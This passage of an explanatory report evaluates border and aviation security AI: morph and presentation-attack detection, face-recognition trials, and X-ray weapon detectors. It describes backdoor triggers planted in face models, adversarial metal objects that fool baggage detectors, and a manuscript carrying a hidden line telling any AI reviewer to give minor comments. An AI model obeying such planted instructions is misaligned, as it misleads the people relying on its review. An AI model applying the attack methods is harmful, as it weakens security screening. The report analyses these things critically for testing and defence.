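Ngan suggested in May 2026 that agencies could run the best detectors in the background and investigate the flagged cases afterwards. This would avoid holding up 200 innocent travellers a day and give agencies a first estimate of how common morphs are. But it would not stop anyone at the border, and agencies would learn nothing about the morphs the detectors missed.

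### Taking the photograph under supervision

The simplest remedy is to stop applicants from supplying their own photographs. If an official takes the photograph and sends it straight to the passport authority, the applicant cannot alter the file. Ngan calls this the most effective defence. Unlike a detector, it does not depend on which software made the morph. An inspector can also check it by following an application from start to finish. The 2022 slides list Norway and Sweden as having live enrolment and Germany as due to follow in 2025.

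The main drawback is that people may have to travel far in thinly populated countries. Ngan and Grother suggest authorising trained and vetted photographers at places such as town halls and post offices to send the pictures directly and securely to the authority, but the protection would then depend on the honesty of many more people.

Supervision also takes years to have its full effect, because a morph accepted just before the rules change can remain in use for ten years where passports are valid that long. A country can also impose supervision only on its own passports, and its border officers have to accept documents from countries that still let applicants submit photographs. Gates will therefore need differential detection for a long time, even if every EU country reforms its passport offices.

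Unattended photo booths are a cheaper compromise, but Ngan and Grother trust them less. An applicant could hold up a tablet showing a morph, so a booth needs to detect presentation attacks as well as protect the file from tampering.

### Masks, prints and screens

CITeR (2025), an American research centre, lists three categories of presentation attack detectors from the ISO/IEC 30107 series of standards. Some analyse only the camera image. Others provoke an involuntary response, for example by changing the light and watching the pupils, and others ask the person to blink or smile at a specific moment. An unpredictable challenge makes it harder to use a prepared recording.

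Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the testing part of the standard, testers present several types of false biometrics and count the detector's mistakes. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector classifies as genuine, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it classifies as attacks. Some morph researchers use the same terms. *FD-MAD* (2026), for example, reports the BPCER at fixed levels of APCER, which shows what share of genuine users a system would turn away at a given level of security.

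Testers calculate the APCER separately for each type of attack, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a detector faces 100 prints, 100 screens and 100 silicone masks, and catches every print and screen but misses 60 of the masks. Its average error rate is 20%, but silicone masks get past it 60% of the time.

In 2023, NIST published an independent test of 82 algorithms that look for presentation attacks in ordinary camera images. Some caught two or three of the nine types of attack, but none caught all nine. Current software may be better, and the test did not cover devices with extra hardware such as depth sensors.

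A passing result covers only the types of attack that the testers tried. If a detector catches all of 150 attempts with one type of mask, the Rule of 3 suggests that it misses fewer than 2% of such attempts. That estimate is optimistic if the testers used the same mask every time, and the 2% limit does not apply to masks made of a different material. A test with physical objects also does not cover injection attacks, in which someone bypasses the camera and feeds an image directly into the system.

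Buyers may not know which attacks a product was tested against. eu-LISA warns that when private laboratories test a product for its vendor, the protocols, datasets and results stay undisclosed. *Biometric Vulnerabilities and Law Enforcement* (Neapolis University Pafos, 2026) cites a finding from Europol's 2025 report on biometric vulnerabilities that the ISO/IEC standards are applied inconsistently across systems and countries. A border agency could require the vendor to disclose every type of attack in the test, with the number of attempts and the error rate for each, and to repeat the test when new types appear.

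### Tampered models

A backdoor is a weakness that someone plants in the model during training, whereas a presentation attack targets an intact system from outside. The attacker adds training images that contain a trigger, such as particular make-up or glasses, and the model learns to associate the trigger with a certain person. The model then works normally until someone wears the trigger, when it may identify the wearer as that person. An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to expose a backdoor, because none of the test photographs contain the trigger. A border agency that buys a finished model may have no access to the training data and no record of who could change it.

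*From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence called TrueBiometric. It flags a photograph if at least three of five AI models that can interpret both images and text detect a trigger in it. It then makes small, calculated changes to the flagged photograph to cancel the trigger's effect. TrueBiometric can clean training data and screen photographs during live face checks. On three benchmark datasets, it detected and corrected 100% of the poisoned images without reducing accuracy on clean ones.

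The perfect score has limited relevance to a passport gate. Wahida and colleagues designed the defence for face identification, whereas a gate verifies people the model has probably never seen. Voting helps only if the five models make different mistakes. If each missed 10% of triggers independently, the majority would miss about 0.9%, but if they all missed the same ones, the majority would still miss 10%. An attacker who knew which models vote could look for a trigger that fools at least three of them. Many travellers wear make-up or glasses, so a gate would need its own test of how often the software alters innocent people's photographs.

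### What a proof against patches covers

Certified detection offers a mathematical guarantee instead of relying on tests against example attacks. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can alter one square patch anywhere in an image, in any way, but cannot change anything outside it. A sticker on a face is roughly this kind of attack.

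The basic method makes many copies of the image, each with a different area masked out, and places the masks so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. That copy is identical to the one the software would have made from the clean image, because the mask hides everything the attacker changed. If the model labels every masked copy of the clean image correctly, it also labels this copy correctly. When a patch makes the model mislabel the full image, the two labels therefore disagree and the software raises a warning.

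This proof fails if the model mislabels even one masked copy of the clean image. Zhou and colleagues' method, HiCert, extends the guarantee to many such images by also raising a warning when the model's confidence in any copy is low. For every image it certifies, HiCert will detect any patch up to the stated size that causes a wrong label, but it does not guarantee that the model will find the right one.

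HiCert was tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs of objects and animals, with patches covering 2% of the image, or a square about 32 pixels wide in a 224 by 224 pixel picture. Certified accuracy, which counts only correctly labelled images that carry the guarantee, was 0.1 percentage points below ordinary accuracy, compared with 9.1 points below for the best earlier method.

That small gap doesn't account for unnecessary warnings. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, a useless detector that warned about every image could certify all of them. HiCert can also warn about harmless images, and at a border each false warning would send a traveller to an officer. The software must also run the model once for every mask. Certifying an image requires knowing its correct label, so an agency can measure how many test images have the guarantee but can't tell whether it covers the traveller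 now at the gate.

The proof does not cover morphs because blending changes pixels across the whole face. No small mask can hide all the changes, so no masked copy is the same as one made from an unaltered photograph. A mask large enough to cover the face would leave the matcher nothing to compare. The proof also assumes that each image has one correct label, but a morph is made to match two people.

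## US tests of face recognition with volunteers and travellers

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests complete face recognition systems, including the camera, the instructions and the behaviour of the people using them. It runs these scenario evaluations at the Maryland Test Facility, a laboratory outside Washington that opened in 2014. Unlike tests on stored photographs, the evaluations also count people whom the system failed to photograph.

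### How a Maryland test works

The facility recruits paid volunteers from the general population. Volunteers state their age, sex and race, and in some tests staff also measure their skin tone with a calibrated instrument. The instrument is useful because estimates of skin lightness from different photographs of the same person can vary widely, as *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) shows.

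For its Biometric Technology Rallies, DHS installs commercial systems in a mock checkpoint and tests them on volunteers who have not practised with them. In 2018 it challenged companies to identify 99% of volunteers within 20 seconds, using equipment that people could operate in five seconds, according to the trade site HSToday. Seven of the 14 capture systems in the 2019 rally averaged under five seconds, Defense Daily reported. After using each system, volunteers pressed one of four buttons, from very happy to very unhappy. Later rallies also scored staffing needs, privacy and differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *DHS biometric rally results show groups pose little challenge to effective matching*.

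DHS publishes the results under code names. A buyer can link a result to a product only if the company reveals its code, and companies with poor results have little reason to do so.

### Failures before the match

In the 2018 rally, 11 face cameras produced 3,324 usable images of 333 people, according to *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020). If everyone used every camera, about 9% of the 3,663 attempts yielded no usable image, and every camera missed at least one person. Biometric Update's *DHS S&T Biometric Technology Rally results suggest face best for fast processing* reported that four matchers in the 2019 rally each identified 100% of volunteers when used with the same capture system, so the choice among those four made no difference when the images were good enough.

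The photograph also matters for liveness checks, which decide whether a camera is capturing a real person or a presentation attack. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial products on selfies from 634 volunteers, taken on three phone models. The vendors had set their products to reject 1% of genuine users. To pass, a product had to reject fewer than 3% on every phone.

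| How the volunteers took the selfie | Products that passed | Predicted rejection rate for a typical product |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guidance | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Automatic capture, without staff | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Low light, with staff guidance | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

One product rejected nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of iPhone users and only 4% of Samsung users. The automatic sessions also used warmer, more frontal lighting, so the lack of staff may not fully explain the increase in those sessions. The experiment included no attacks, so a product could look robust because it accepted almost anything.

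### Identity checks by phone

Travellers increasingly use their own phones to deal with border agencies. Members of Global Entry, the US programme for pre-approved travellers, can report their arrival through an app at some airports. The Department's 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally separately tested three steps of such a remote check: matching a selfie to an identity document, detecting attacks on the selfie camera, and detecting forged documents.

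The matching test involved 16 systems and 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten systems met all the minimum thresholds and five met the stricter goals. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reported that taking the selfie caused little trouble, but that some products failed to crop or extract the photograph from the document. Three products had a false non-match rate (FNMR) above 50%, and the facility's researchers thought configuration or image processing might be the cause.

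The results for liveness were worse. Only one of 12 products that analyse the selfie alone met the minimum threshold for catching attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That product missed 1.7% of attacks, rejected under 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. The best of six products that ask the user to do something missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users and took 18 seconds. Paravision (2026), which makes the selfie-only product that met the threshold, reports a DHS finding that some of the interactive products had higher error rates for older people.

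Document checks performed worst. Six of the seven products missed the threshold for accepting genuine documents, for rejecting forgeries, or both, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The product that wrongly rejected the fewest genuine documents (0.6%) accepted 13.8% of forgeries. Accepting forgeries undermines the matching results, because an accurate matcher will match a criminal's selfie to the criminal's own photograph on a forged licence.

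### Why errors differ between groups

A false match occurs when software gives two strangers a high enough similarity score. *Quantifying the Extent* compared the 2018 volunteers using five commercial face algorithms. All five gave higher scores to strangers of the same sex and race, but an iris matcher tested on the same people did not. In the 2025 selfie test, the median system's false match rate (FMR) was 11 times as high when impostors demographically resembled the document holder. Only seven of the 16 systems had an acceptable FMR for these impostors. NIST therefore advises testers to measure the FMR on pairs of similar age, sex and ethnicity.

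Training data can add to differences in error rates between demographic groups. NIST's 2019 study found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Many algorithms had high false match rates for East Asian faces, but several developed in China did not, which suggests that developers can reduce the gap by training on more suitable faces.

A false non-match becomes more likely the more two photographs of the same person differ. A camera that underexposes dark skin loses detail, and a child's face changes quickly after the passport photograph. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) analysed the 11 cameras from the 2018 rally and found that darker skin was associated with slower transactions and lower similarity scores for photographs of the same person. The size of the effect depended heavily on the camera. NIST's 2019 study found that false non-match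 rates often differed by less than a factor of three between demographic groups, a smaller gap than for false match rates.

The two errors therefore need different remedies. Better lighting can reduce false rejections of people with dark skin, but it will not stop the network from confusing two strangers whom it confuses even in perfect photographs. A stricter threshold would separate more of these pairs, but it would also reject more genuine travellers from every group.

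*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) describes a US General Services Administration test of five remote identity products on 3,991 people. One product treated all groups about equally but wrongly rejected roughly one person in ten. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others.

In January 2025 the Department published a review of its own face recognition and face capture systems, which a 2023 internal directive had required it to test for bias. The review reported high match rates across demographic groups. These rates suggest that the systems recognise rightful travellers well, but they do not show that the systems reject impostors equally well in every group. Volunteer tests also have limited power to detect small differences between groups. If a system recognises all 100 members of a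 group, its true failure rate for that group could still be up to about 3%, by the Rule of 3.

### What CBP's 98% counts

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency that runs border checks, announced in October 2026 that it had verified more than a billion travellers with face recognition and that the accuracy was above 98%. According to Infobae's *Más de 1.000 millones de viajeros ya fueron verificados con reconocimiento facial* (2026), CBP also said the system had detected over 600,000 overstays and 2,300 impostors since 2018.

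The announcement, as Infobae and Biometric Update's *CBP face biometrics reach 1B travelers checked in 25 years since 9/11* report it, does not define accuracy. Accuracy most plausibly means the share of photographed travellers whom the software matched to the right picture. If so, up to 20 million of the billion checks failed, and an officer or airline employee had to look at the documents instead. The figure is very unlikely to be the share of all travellers whom the system classified correctly, because impostors appear to be so rare that a gate that let everyone through would score higher.

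Nobody knows how many impostors got through, so the number caught doesn't give a detection rate either. The number of overstays is even weaker evidence of matching accuracy, because CBP finds overstays by comparing entry and exit dates.

Government auditors have examined problems that a match rate does not measure, such as passengers who are never photographed. In September 2018 the Department's inspector general reported on a pilot at airport departure gates, where CBP had biometrically confirmed only 85% of passengers. The causes included poor network connections, too few dedicated staff and rushed boarding after delays. Missing or poor photographs also made matching unreliable for some age groups and nationalities. Two years later the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the departure system exceeded its accuracy goals but missed its goal of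 photographing 97% of passengers, because airlines did not photograph everyone. CBP's staff also received no alert when performance fell below the minimum.

A match rate of 98% is compatible with either finding. If airline staff photograph 87 of every 100 passengers and the software matches 98% of those, the system confirms 85. Both audits are old, and CBP has since expanded departure checks to 66 airports. A 2022 inspector general audit found that CBP followed its policies for resolving failed matches at airports, but it did not measure the error rate. A current figure for all passengers, including those not photographed, would be more useful than the 98%.

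### Travellers who keep walking

CBP is starting to photograph Global Entry members as they walk, so they no longer need to stop at a kiosk. *No more kiosks* (Cudahy, 2026) reported that trials were running at six airports in June 2026. According to PhillyVoice's *Philly airport is first to use new facial recognition technology that lets* (2026), Philadelphia began regular use on 13 October, and CBP plans to equip 38 terminals at 30 airports. Members whom the software doesn't recognise may have to show documents or see an officer.

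CBP's requirements include photographing 99% of travellers, with acceptable quality in 98% of images and a "no match" result for at most 5%, according to *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals* (Kimery, 2026). CBP would tolerate more than twice as many failed matches as its 98% claim implies. This is reasonable if enough officers are on hand, but the three limits mostly protect convenience. An impostor test would need a separate limit on false matches.

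Earlier results apply only in part. Global Entry members have supplied their details and attended an interview, so their reference photographs should be good, but a walking traveller may look down, turn away or be hidden by someone else's hat. The most similar Maryland test was the 2022 rally, in which 575 volunteers walked through a checkpoint in small groups. DHS combined four camera systems with ten matchers, and Defense Daily reported that 17 of the 40 combinations reached the minimum identification rate. Two other camera vendors had dropped out before testing began. Only a test of the installed equipment can show whether products have improved in the four years since.

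DHS followed a better sequence for pedestrians leaving Texas over the Progreso International Bridge. It built a replica of the walkway in Maryland, let companies adjust their systems there, and in May 2026 moved three of the systems to the bridge, where they had to work despite umbrellas, sunglasses, changing daylight and night. A CBP official said that image capture "exceeded expectations", but the Department published no capture rates, match errors or results by group, according to Biometric Update's *CBP tests walk-through facial recognition for long-elusive land-border biometric exit*. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how well the replica predicted conditions on the bridge.

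### The officer's second look

Officers are supposed to notice when the software makes a mistake. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how much the software's answer influences the person checking it. They asked 376 volunteers at the Maryland facility to judge 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certainly different to certainly the same, and analysed 343 of the responses. Some volunteers saw only the faces, while others also saw a label, supposedly from a computer or another person, that read "same person" or "different people". For each pair, half of the volunteers shown labels saw one label and half saw the other, so half the labels were wrong.

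| Label | Different people judged the same | Same person judged the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before answering "same", but did not measurably reduce their ability to tell faces apart. Labels from a computer and from a human had almost identical effects, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement than a computer's.

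The same laboratory repeated the experiment with a new group in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions on human* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022). It found a similar shift on uncovered faces, where false acceptances rose from 16% with a "different" label to 21% with a "same" label. When a digital mask covered one of the faces, false acceptances rose from 13% to 33%. People evidently rely on the software more when they can see less. Telling participants how often the algorithm was right reduced the extra influence that masks had caused.

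An independent group reached a compatible result with a more realistic aid. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, gave 129 people advice from a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and told them so. The participants' accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have done better by always following the advice. They overruled some of the system's correct answers and abandoned some of their own correct answers when the system was wrong. The system made only six errors in 78 trials, so the study gives at best a rough idea of how time pressure affects people's ability to catch such errors.

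Real impostors are much rarer than the mismatches in these experiments, and officers can question a traveller or inspect the passport. Most participants were untrained, but experience alone may not help much. Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which professionals who compared faces at work did no better than novices, although specialist examiners did do better.

The mistakes that reach an officer are also unusually hard to spot, because the software has already rejected the strangers who look least alike. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, showed 801 untrained people unlabelled pairs of strangers whom commercial algorithms had scored as similar. The reviewers mistook 8.5% of pairs for the same person when the pairs came from thresholds with an FMR between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. They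 mistook 21% when the pairs came from the strictest range, between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

A strict threshold would still let far fewer impostors past both the software and the reviewers. Moving from the loosest range to the strictest cuts the software's false matches about a hundredfold, while the share of those matches that reviewers miss rises only two and a half times. The reviewers also judged a third of genuine pairs to be different people, so giving them the final decision would delay many legitimate travellers.

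Edakoth and colleagues found that people had more difficulty catching some algorithms' errors than others', and they suggest that buyers take this into account. Their evidence for ranking particular products is weak. Each algorithm contributed only three pairs of strangers per range, so one pair of lookalikes included by chance could change the ranking.

### Searches away from the border

Immigration and border officers use a face recognition app called Mobile Fortify in the field, where identifying someone is harder than at an airport. At an airport, the software can search a small gallery made from the flight's passenger list, and the traveller has a passport. On a street, the officer may have no name to start from, and the person may not be in the gallery. Tests that count how often a system finds enrolled volunteers do not measure how often it names the wrong person in that situation.

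The gallery may also be far larger. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 300 passengers would rarely produce a false match, but a search of a hypothetical 100 million photographs would produce about 100. For the larger search to produce false matches as rarely as the smaller one, the rate would have to be one in 330 billion, far stricter than any rate at which Edakoth and colleagues could test reviewers. They expect people to do even worse at stricter settings, and larger galleries contain more extreme lookalikes.

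Street photographs may also be dark or taken at an angle. The low-light experiment with selfies showed how much the result can depend on the phone, though its error rates don't apply to matching because it tested liveness software. A false match on the street may lead to someone's detention, whereas a failed match at a gate usually leads to a document check. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported testimony from a CBP official that the app had returned two wrong names for a woman in custody.

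Accuracy at airport gates is therefore weak evidence that a field app will be accurate. IDSL, the laboratory that staffs the Maryland facility, has advised Maryland's legislature to choose candidate algorithms from NIST's results and then test them with images, galleries and demographics like those in the intended use. It also recommends checking that the version on sale is the one that was tested. For a field app, such a test would include volunteers who are not in the gallery. Officers would photograph them outdoors with the officers' usual phones, and the test would count how many of them the officer and the app together identify as somebody else.

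## Detecting prohibited items in X-ray images

Software that reads baggage X-rays has to recognise any pistol, knife or battery, at any angle and under whatever else is in the bag. Unlike a passport gate, it has no reference image to compare with, and the owner may have packed the bag to defeat it. Airports can buy software that has undergone official laboratory tests, but customs services have no common test for theirs.

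### How the scanner makes an image

An X-ray scanner sends a beam through the bag and measures how much of it reaches the other side at each point. For a single material of thickness *x*, the intensity falls from *I*₀ to

*I* = *I*₀ · exp(−μ*x*)

where μ, the attenuation coefficient, depends on the material and on the energy of the X-rays. One reading cannot separate the material from its thickness, because a thin steel plate and a thick block of plastic may stop the same share of the beam. Dual-energy scanners therefore take two readings, typically at tube voltages of about 80 and 140 kilovolts, according to Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026), in *CRaFT-XDet*. At the lower energy, μ grows roughly with the fourth power of the atomic number, so doubling the atomic number makes a material about 16 times as absorbent. At the higher energy, μ depends mainly on density. The scanner combines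 the readings to estimate the type of material and colours the image to match, usually orange for organic matter, blue for metal and green for materials in between.

In a photograph, the object in front hides the one behind. In an X-ray image both appear, blended together. If a laptop lets through half the beam and a knife under it lets through a fifth, only a tenth gets through where they cross. In logarithms, the contributions add up:

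ln(*I*₀/*I*) = μ₁*x*₁ + μ₂*x*₂ + …

Two readings per pixel are enough to estimate the material and thickness of one object, but not of two overlapping objects, which have four unknowns. Colour then becomes unreliable, and the software has to rely more on outlines, which also merge.

Computed tomography (CT) scanners reduce the problem by combining many views into a three-dimensional image, but they are slower and cost much more. The vast majority of scanners in use still produce flat images, usually from a single direction (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025, *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*).

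### From image to boxes and scores

A detector runs the image through a neural network called a backbone, which picks out features such as edges and shapes. Convolutional networks build these up from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while transformers also compare distant parts of the image directly. The detection head then proposes rectangular boxes, each with a position, an item type and a confidence score. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, and many detectors also remove duplicates. Developers train the detector on images in which people have drawn the correct boxes.

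To mark a detector's answers, testers measure how well each box overlaps the correct one:

IoU (intersection over union) = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one of them covers

Testers commonly accept a box if its IoU is at least 0.5. If the correct box measures 10 by 10 pixels and the detector draws one of the same size three pixels to the side, the IoU is 70/130, or 0.54, so the tester accepts it. If the box is four pixels to the side, the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43, and the tester records a false detection and a missed item.

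Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real items that it finds. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so it summarises performance across all thresholds. Researchers average it over all item types to get the mean average precision (mAP), which ranges from 0 to 1.

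### Ten detectors on six datasets

Cani and colleagues compared ten detectors on six public datasets under the same conditions, because earlier papers often used different data splits and measures. The table gives the lowest and highest mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

| Dataset | Images | Contents | mAP of the ten detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPIXray | 8,885 | Knives and scissors, partly covered by other objects | 0.79–0.93 |
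| CLCXray | 9,565 | Blades and liquid containers | 0.71–0.77 |
| SIXray | 11,401 | Guns, knives and tools from subway stations | 0.83–0.91 |
| HiXray | 45,364 | Chargers, liquids and electronics from an airport | 0.81–0.86 |
| PIDray, one item per image | 9,482 | Twelve types, including guns and bullets | 0.83–0.92 |
| PIDray, hidden items | 5,055 | The same types, deliberately concealed | 0.68–0.80 |
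| EDS | 14,219 | Everyday objects, tested on a scanner not used in training | 0.42–0.65 |

(The two PIDray rows cover only test images. The other counts are for whole datasets.)

No detector performed best in every test. Dense metal objects and large objects were generally easier to find than liquids in plastic. Deliberately concealing items lowered every detector's score, which is a concern for border use because smugglers hide items.

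When Cani and colleagues added three modules designed for X-ray images to a standard detector, its score fell on all six datasets. This runs against the common view, argued by Li, Jia and colleagues (2025) in *CSPCL*, that detectors designed for ordinary photographs do poorly on X-rays because overlapping objects mix an item's features with the background's. The modules date from 2019 to 2021 and were designed for older detectors, so specialised designs may still be useful, but a buyer should ask for a comparison with an ordinary modern detector.

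The transformer with the highest average score took 187 milliseconds per image on a consumer graphics card, compared with 5 to 8 milliseconds for the fastest detectors. That should be fast enough for a baggage lane, which handles a bag every few seconds, but too slow for some video tasks.

### When the scanner changes

Of these datasets, EDS most closely matches what happens when an airport replaces its equipment. It contains images of bags packed with ten types of everyday object and scanned on three machines that differed in design and wear. Researchers train a detector on images from one machine and test it on another, in all six combinations. The best detector in the comparison averaged about 0.65, with results from 0.56 to 0.70 depending on the pair of scanners. The comparison includes no detector trained and tested on the same EDS machine, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall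 is due to the change of scanner.

Heidari, Wang and Zuo (2025), in *ALDI-ray*, used the same dataset to test a remedy that requires images from the new scanner but no labels. It uses two copies of the detector, called the teacher and the student. The teacher processes a lightly altered version of each unlabelled image, and the student is trained to reproduce the teacher's output from a heavily altered version. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the two improve together.

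An older detector averaged 40% mAP on an unfamiliar scanner without this adaptation and 56% with it. Switching to a transformer backbone as well raised the average to about 73%. Heidari and colleagues do not report results for the transformer without adaptation, so some of that last gain may come from a better network.

The overall averages also hide a drop in performance on umbrellas, for which average precision fell from 85.2% to 77.1%, while for knives it rose from 16.5% to 41.4%. Airports don't search for umbrellas, but an update could lower average precision for pistols in the same way while the overall score improved. A test of a new version should therefore set a minimum score for each type of item.

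Hossain and colleagues report much smaller losses. They trained a detector on SIXray, where it reached an mAP of 0.94, and then tested it without retraining on OPIXray (0.89) and HiXray (0.82). They attribute this to a training method that discourages the model from relying on the background or on quirks of the scanner. There are several reasons for doubt:

- The item types barely overlap. SIXray has guns, knives and tools, while HiXray has laptops, phones, chargers and water, and the paper does not explain how a model trained on the first set could name the items in the second.
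- The detector never received separate readings at two energies. Hossain and colleagues approximated them from the colours of the finished image, as they acknowledge.
- Under a stricter overlap rule the score fell from 0.80 to 0.42 on OPIXray, which they blame on differences between scanners. But in the 2025 comparison, detectors trained on OPIXray itself scored only 0.34 to 0.43 under that rule, so the dataset is probably the cause.
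- The manuscript contains a stray sentence asking any reviewer who uploads it to ChatGPT to give minor comments.

Until someone repeats the work, it is weak evidence that a detector can move between scanners without retraining.

### Why average precision is not a detection rate

A checkpoint runs a detector at one threshold, and average precision does not show how many items the detector misses there. An mAP of 0.9 therefore does not necessarily mean that a detector finds 90% of weapons. For a single item type, a detector with an average precision of 0.9 might find 90% of the items without a false alarm and never find the rest, or it might be able to find every item if staff accept that one alarm in ten is false.

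Precision also depends on how many harmless bags are in the test, and a false alarm rate can't be calculated without them. Every image in OPIXray contains at least one prohibited item. The original SIXray collection had more than a million images, of which under 1% were labelled as containing a prohibited item, but the version with bounding boxes has only 11,401 images and leaves out nearly all the harmless bags.

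Hossain and colleagues also give results at a single threshold, treating all prohibited items as one type. The detector found 1,697 items, missed 110 and raised 521 false alarms, so its recall was 94% and its precision 77%. The paper doesn't give the number of harmless bags, which is needed to calculate the false alarm rate. Assuming one false alarm per bag, the rate would be about 10% for 5,000 harmless bags and about 0.1% for 500,000. At an airport, where weapons are rare, most alarms would be false at either rate.

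The benchmark also penalises errors that hardly matter at a checkpoint. If the detector recognises a pistol but draws the box around it inaccurately, staff will still open the bag. Airports therefore need a detection rate for each type of item and a false alarm rate per bag, both measured at the threshold they will use and on bags like those their passengers carry.

### Objects made to fool the detector

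Stickers that fool cameras don't work on baggage scanners, because colour and printed patterns barely show up in X-ray images. *X-Adv* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show that physical objects can be used to attack the software that detects prohibited items. The researchers made small metal objects with shapes that interfere with detection and packed them near prohibited items without covering those items. The objects made detectors less accurate on images from a commercial scanner. Some of the objects had been designed using a substitute model, without access to the one under attack, so keeping a product's software secret gives only partial protection.

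The experiment does not show that products now on sale would fail, but known defences are incomplete. Liu and colleagues found that training on more varied images made detectors more resistant, but software built to recognise the hostile objects was not highly accurate. Hossain and colleagues included hostile changes to images in their training, but report no tests with physical objects.

Zhou and colleagues' mathematical guarantee against patches seems more promising in one respect, because an object in a bag changes the image only where its shadow falls. But their method assumes one patch and one correct label per image, while a suitcase may hold several prohibited items and an attacker can pack more than one object designed to fool the detector.

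A human screener may be a better defence, because a person can notice an odd piece of metal even when the software misses the knife beside it. EU rules now permit screeners to skip the images of bags for which the software raises no alarm, which would remove this protection for those bags.

### How airport equipment gets approved

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires a screener to view every image from ordinary X-ray equipment for cabin baggage. If the equipment detects explosives automatically, software for detecting prohibited items may analyse the images instead, and the screener handles only the software's alarms. Airports may install such software only if it has an EU Stamp, a marking for approved security equipment, or if the stamp is pending.

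The main route to the stamp is a testing programme run by the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of 44 states. According to ECAC (2025), a full test starts with a small trial to see whether the product is worth testing. The product then goes through the main statistical test against the standard, followed by exploratory measurements that may indicate how it would behave in use. Seven test centres take part, one of them American.

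The performance requirements are classified. The manufacturer trains the test centre's staff to use the equipment but may not attend the test. Afterwards it gets an oral debriefing that refers to the threats by code. For most kinds of equipment, the debriefing covers detection rates and the false alarm rate in the laboratory. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to tune a product to the test and for smugglers to learn what the product misses. It also means passengers and researchers don't know what share of weapons an approved product may miss.

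ECAC also tests equipment only in laboratories, not at airports, with one partial exception for equipment that detects explosive vapours. The programme's main page, *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*, says that a listing is not an approval or certification by ECAC, and that national authorities make that decision. SeeTrue (2026), an Israeli developer, nevertheless announced that its software had received "ECAC certification". The company also says that it obtained national certification in the Netherlands in April 2025. Britain has its own *Aviation security screening approved equipment list* and requires equipment to meet both UK and international standards.

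As of 28 July, ECAC (2026) listed only two products for detecting prohibited items. Both are at Standard 1, the only one of the three levels in EU rules that any product has reached so far. SeeTrue's entry covers version 41.11.0 of its algorithm on two named scanners. The other product, from Smiths Detection, is approved for screening in which staff look only at alarms, according to Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection’s automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*. Both entries give the part numbers of the trays, because a tray appears in every image and can affect detection. Both products run on CT scanners, so results on public datasets of flat images are a poor guide to how well they work.

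### Updates to an approved model

Listing an exact configuration guards against distribution shift. An airport that buys a listed scanner, algorithm and tray gets what the laboratory tested, and a supplier cannot replace the model without notice. ECAC's (2026) list of explosives scanners has separate entries for versions 12.02.30 and 12.02.34 of one manufacturer's algorithm, dated nearly seven months apart.

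This works well for software that changes once or twice a year. Machine learning developers may want to retrain far more often, as new weapons, new electronics or new scanners appear. ECAC offers three routes:

| Change | Test |
|---|---|
| New hardware | Full test in a laboratory |
| New detection algorithm on identical hardware | Re-test on raw data stored during an earlier full test |
| Change that does not affect detection, such as a new battery | Review of the change |

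Testing on stored data is a sensible compromise because the laboratory does not have to pack and scan the bags again. But writing and endorsing the report usually takes a total of 17 to 75 days after the test, so a model retrained every month could be out of date before its result arrives.

Stored data also cannot contain a weapon that appeared after the full test, though that weapon may be the reason for retraining. Another weakness is that each attempt gives an inadequate version another chance to pass by luck. If a manufacturer submitted ten such versions, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 40%, assuming independent results. Results on the same stored bags would not be fully independent, but a manufacturer could still gradually arrive at a model that works better on those bags than on others.

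Adapting a detector to each scanner, as Heidari and colleagues did, fits the system even less well. An airport with 50 scanners could end up with 50 slightly different models, none of which would be the one the laboratory tested.

Freezing the model also has risks, because scanners wear out and passengers buy new devices. ECAC's results have no expiry date, and a product stays listed until its standard becomes obsolete. Airports could run a new version in the background, as Ngan suggested for morph detectors, and have staff examine the bags on which it disagrees with the approved one. This would supplement an official re-test but not replace it, because it wouldn't reveal items that both versions miss.

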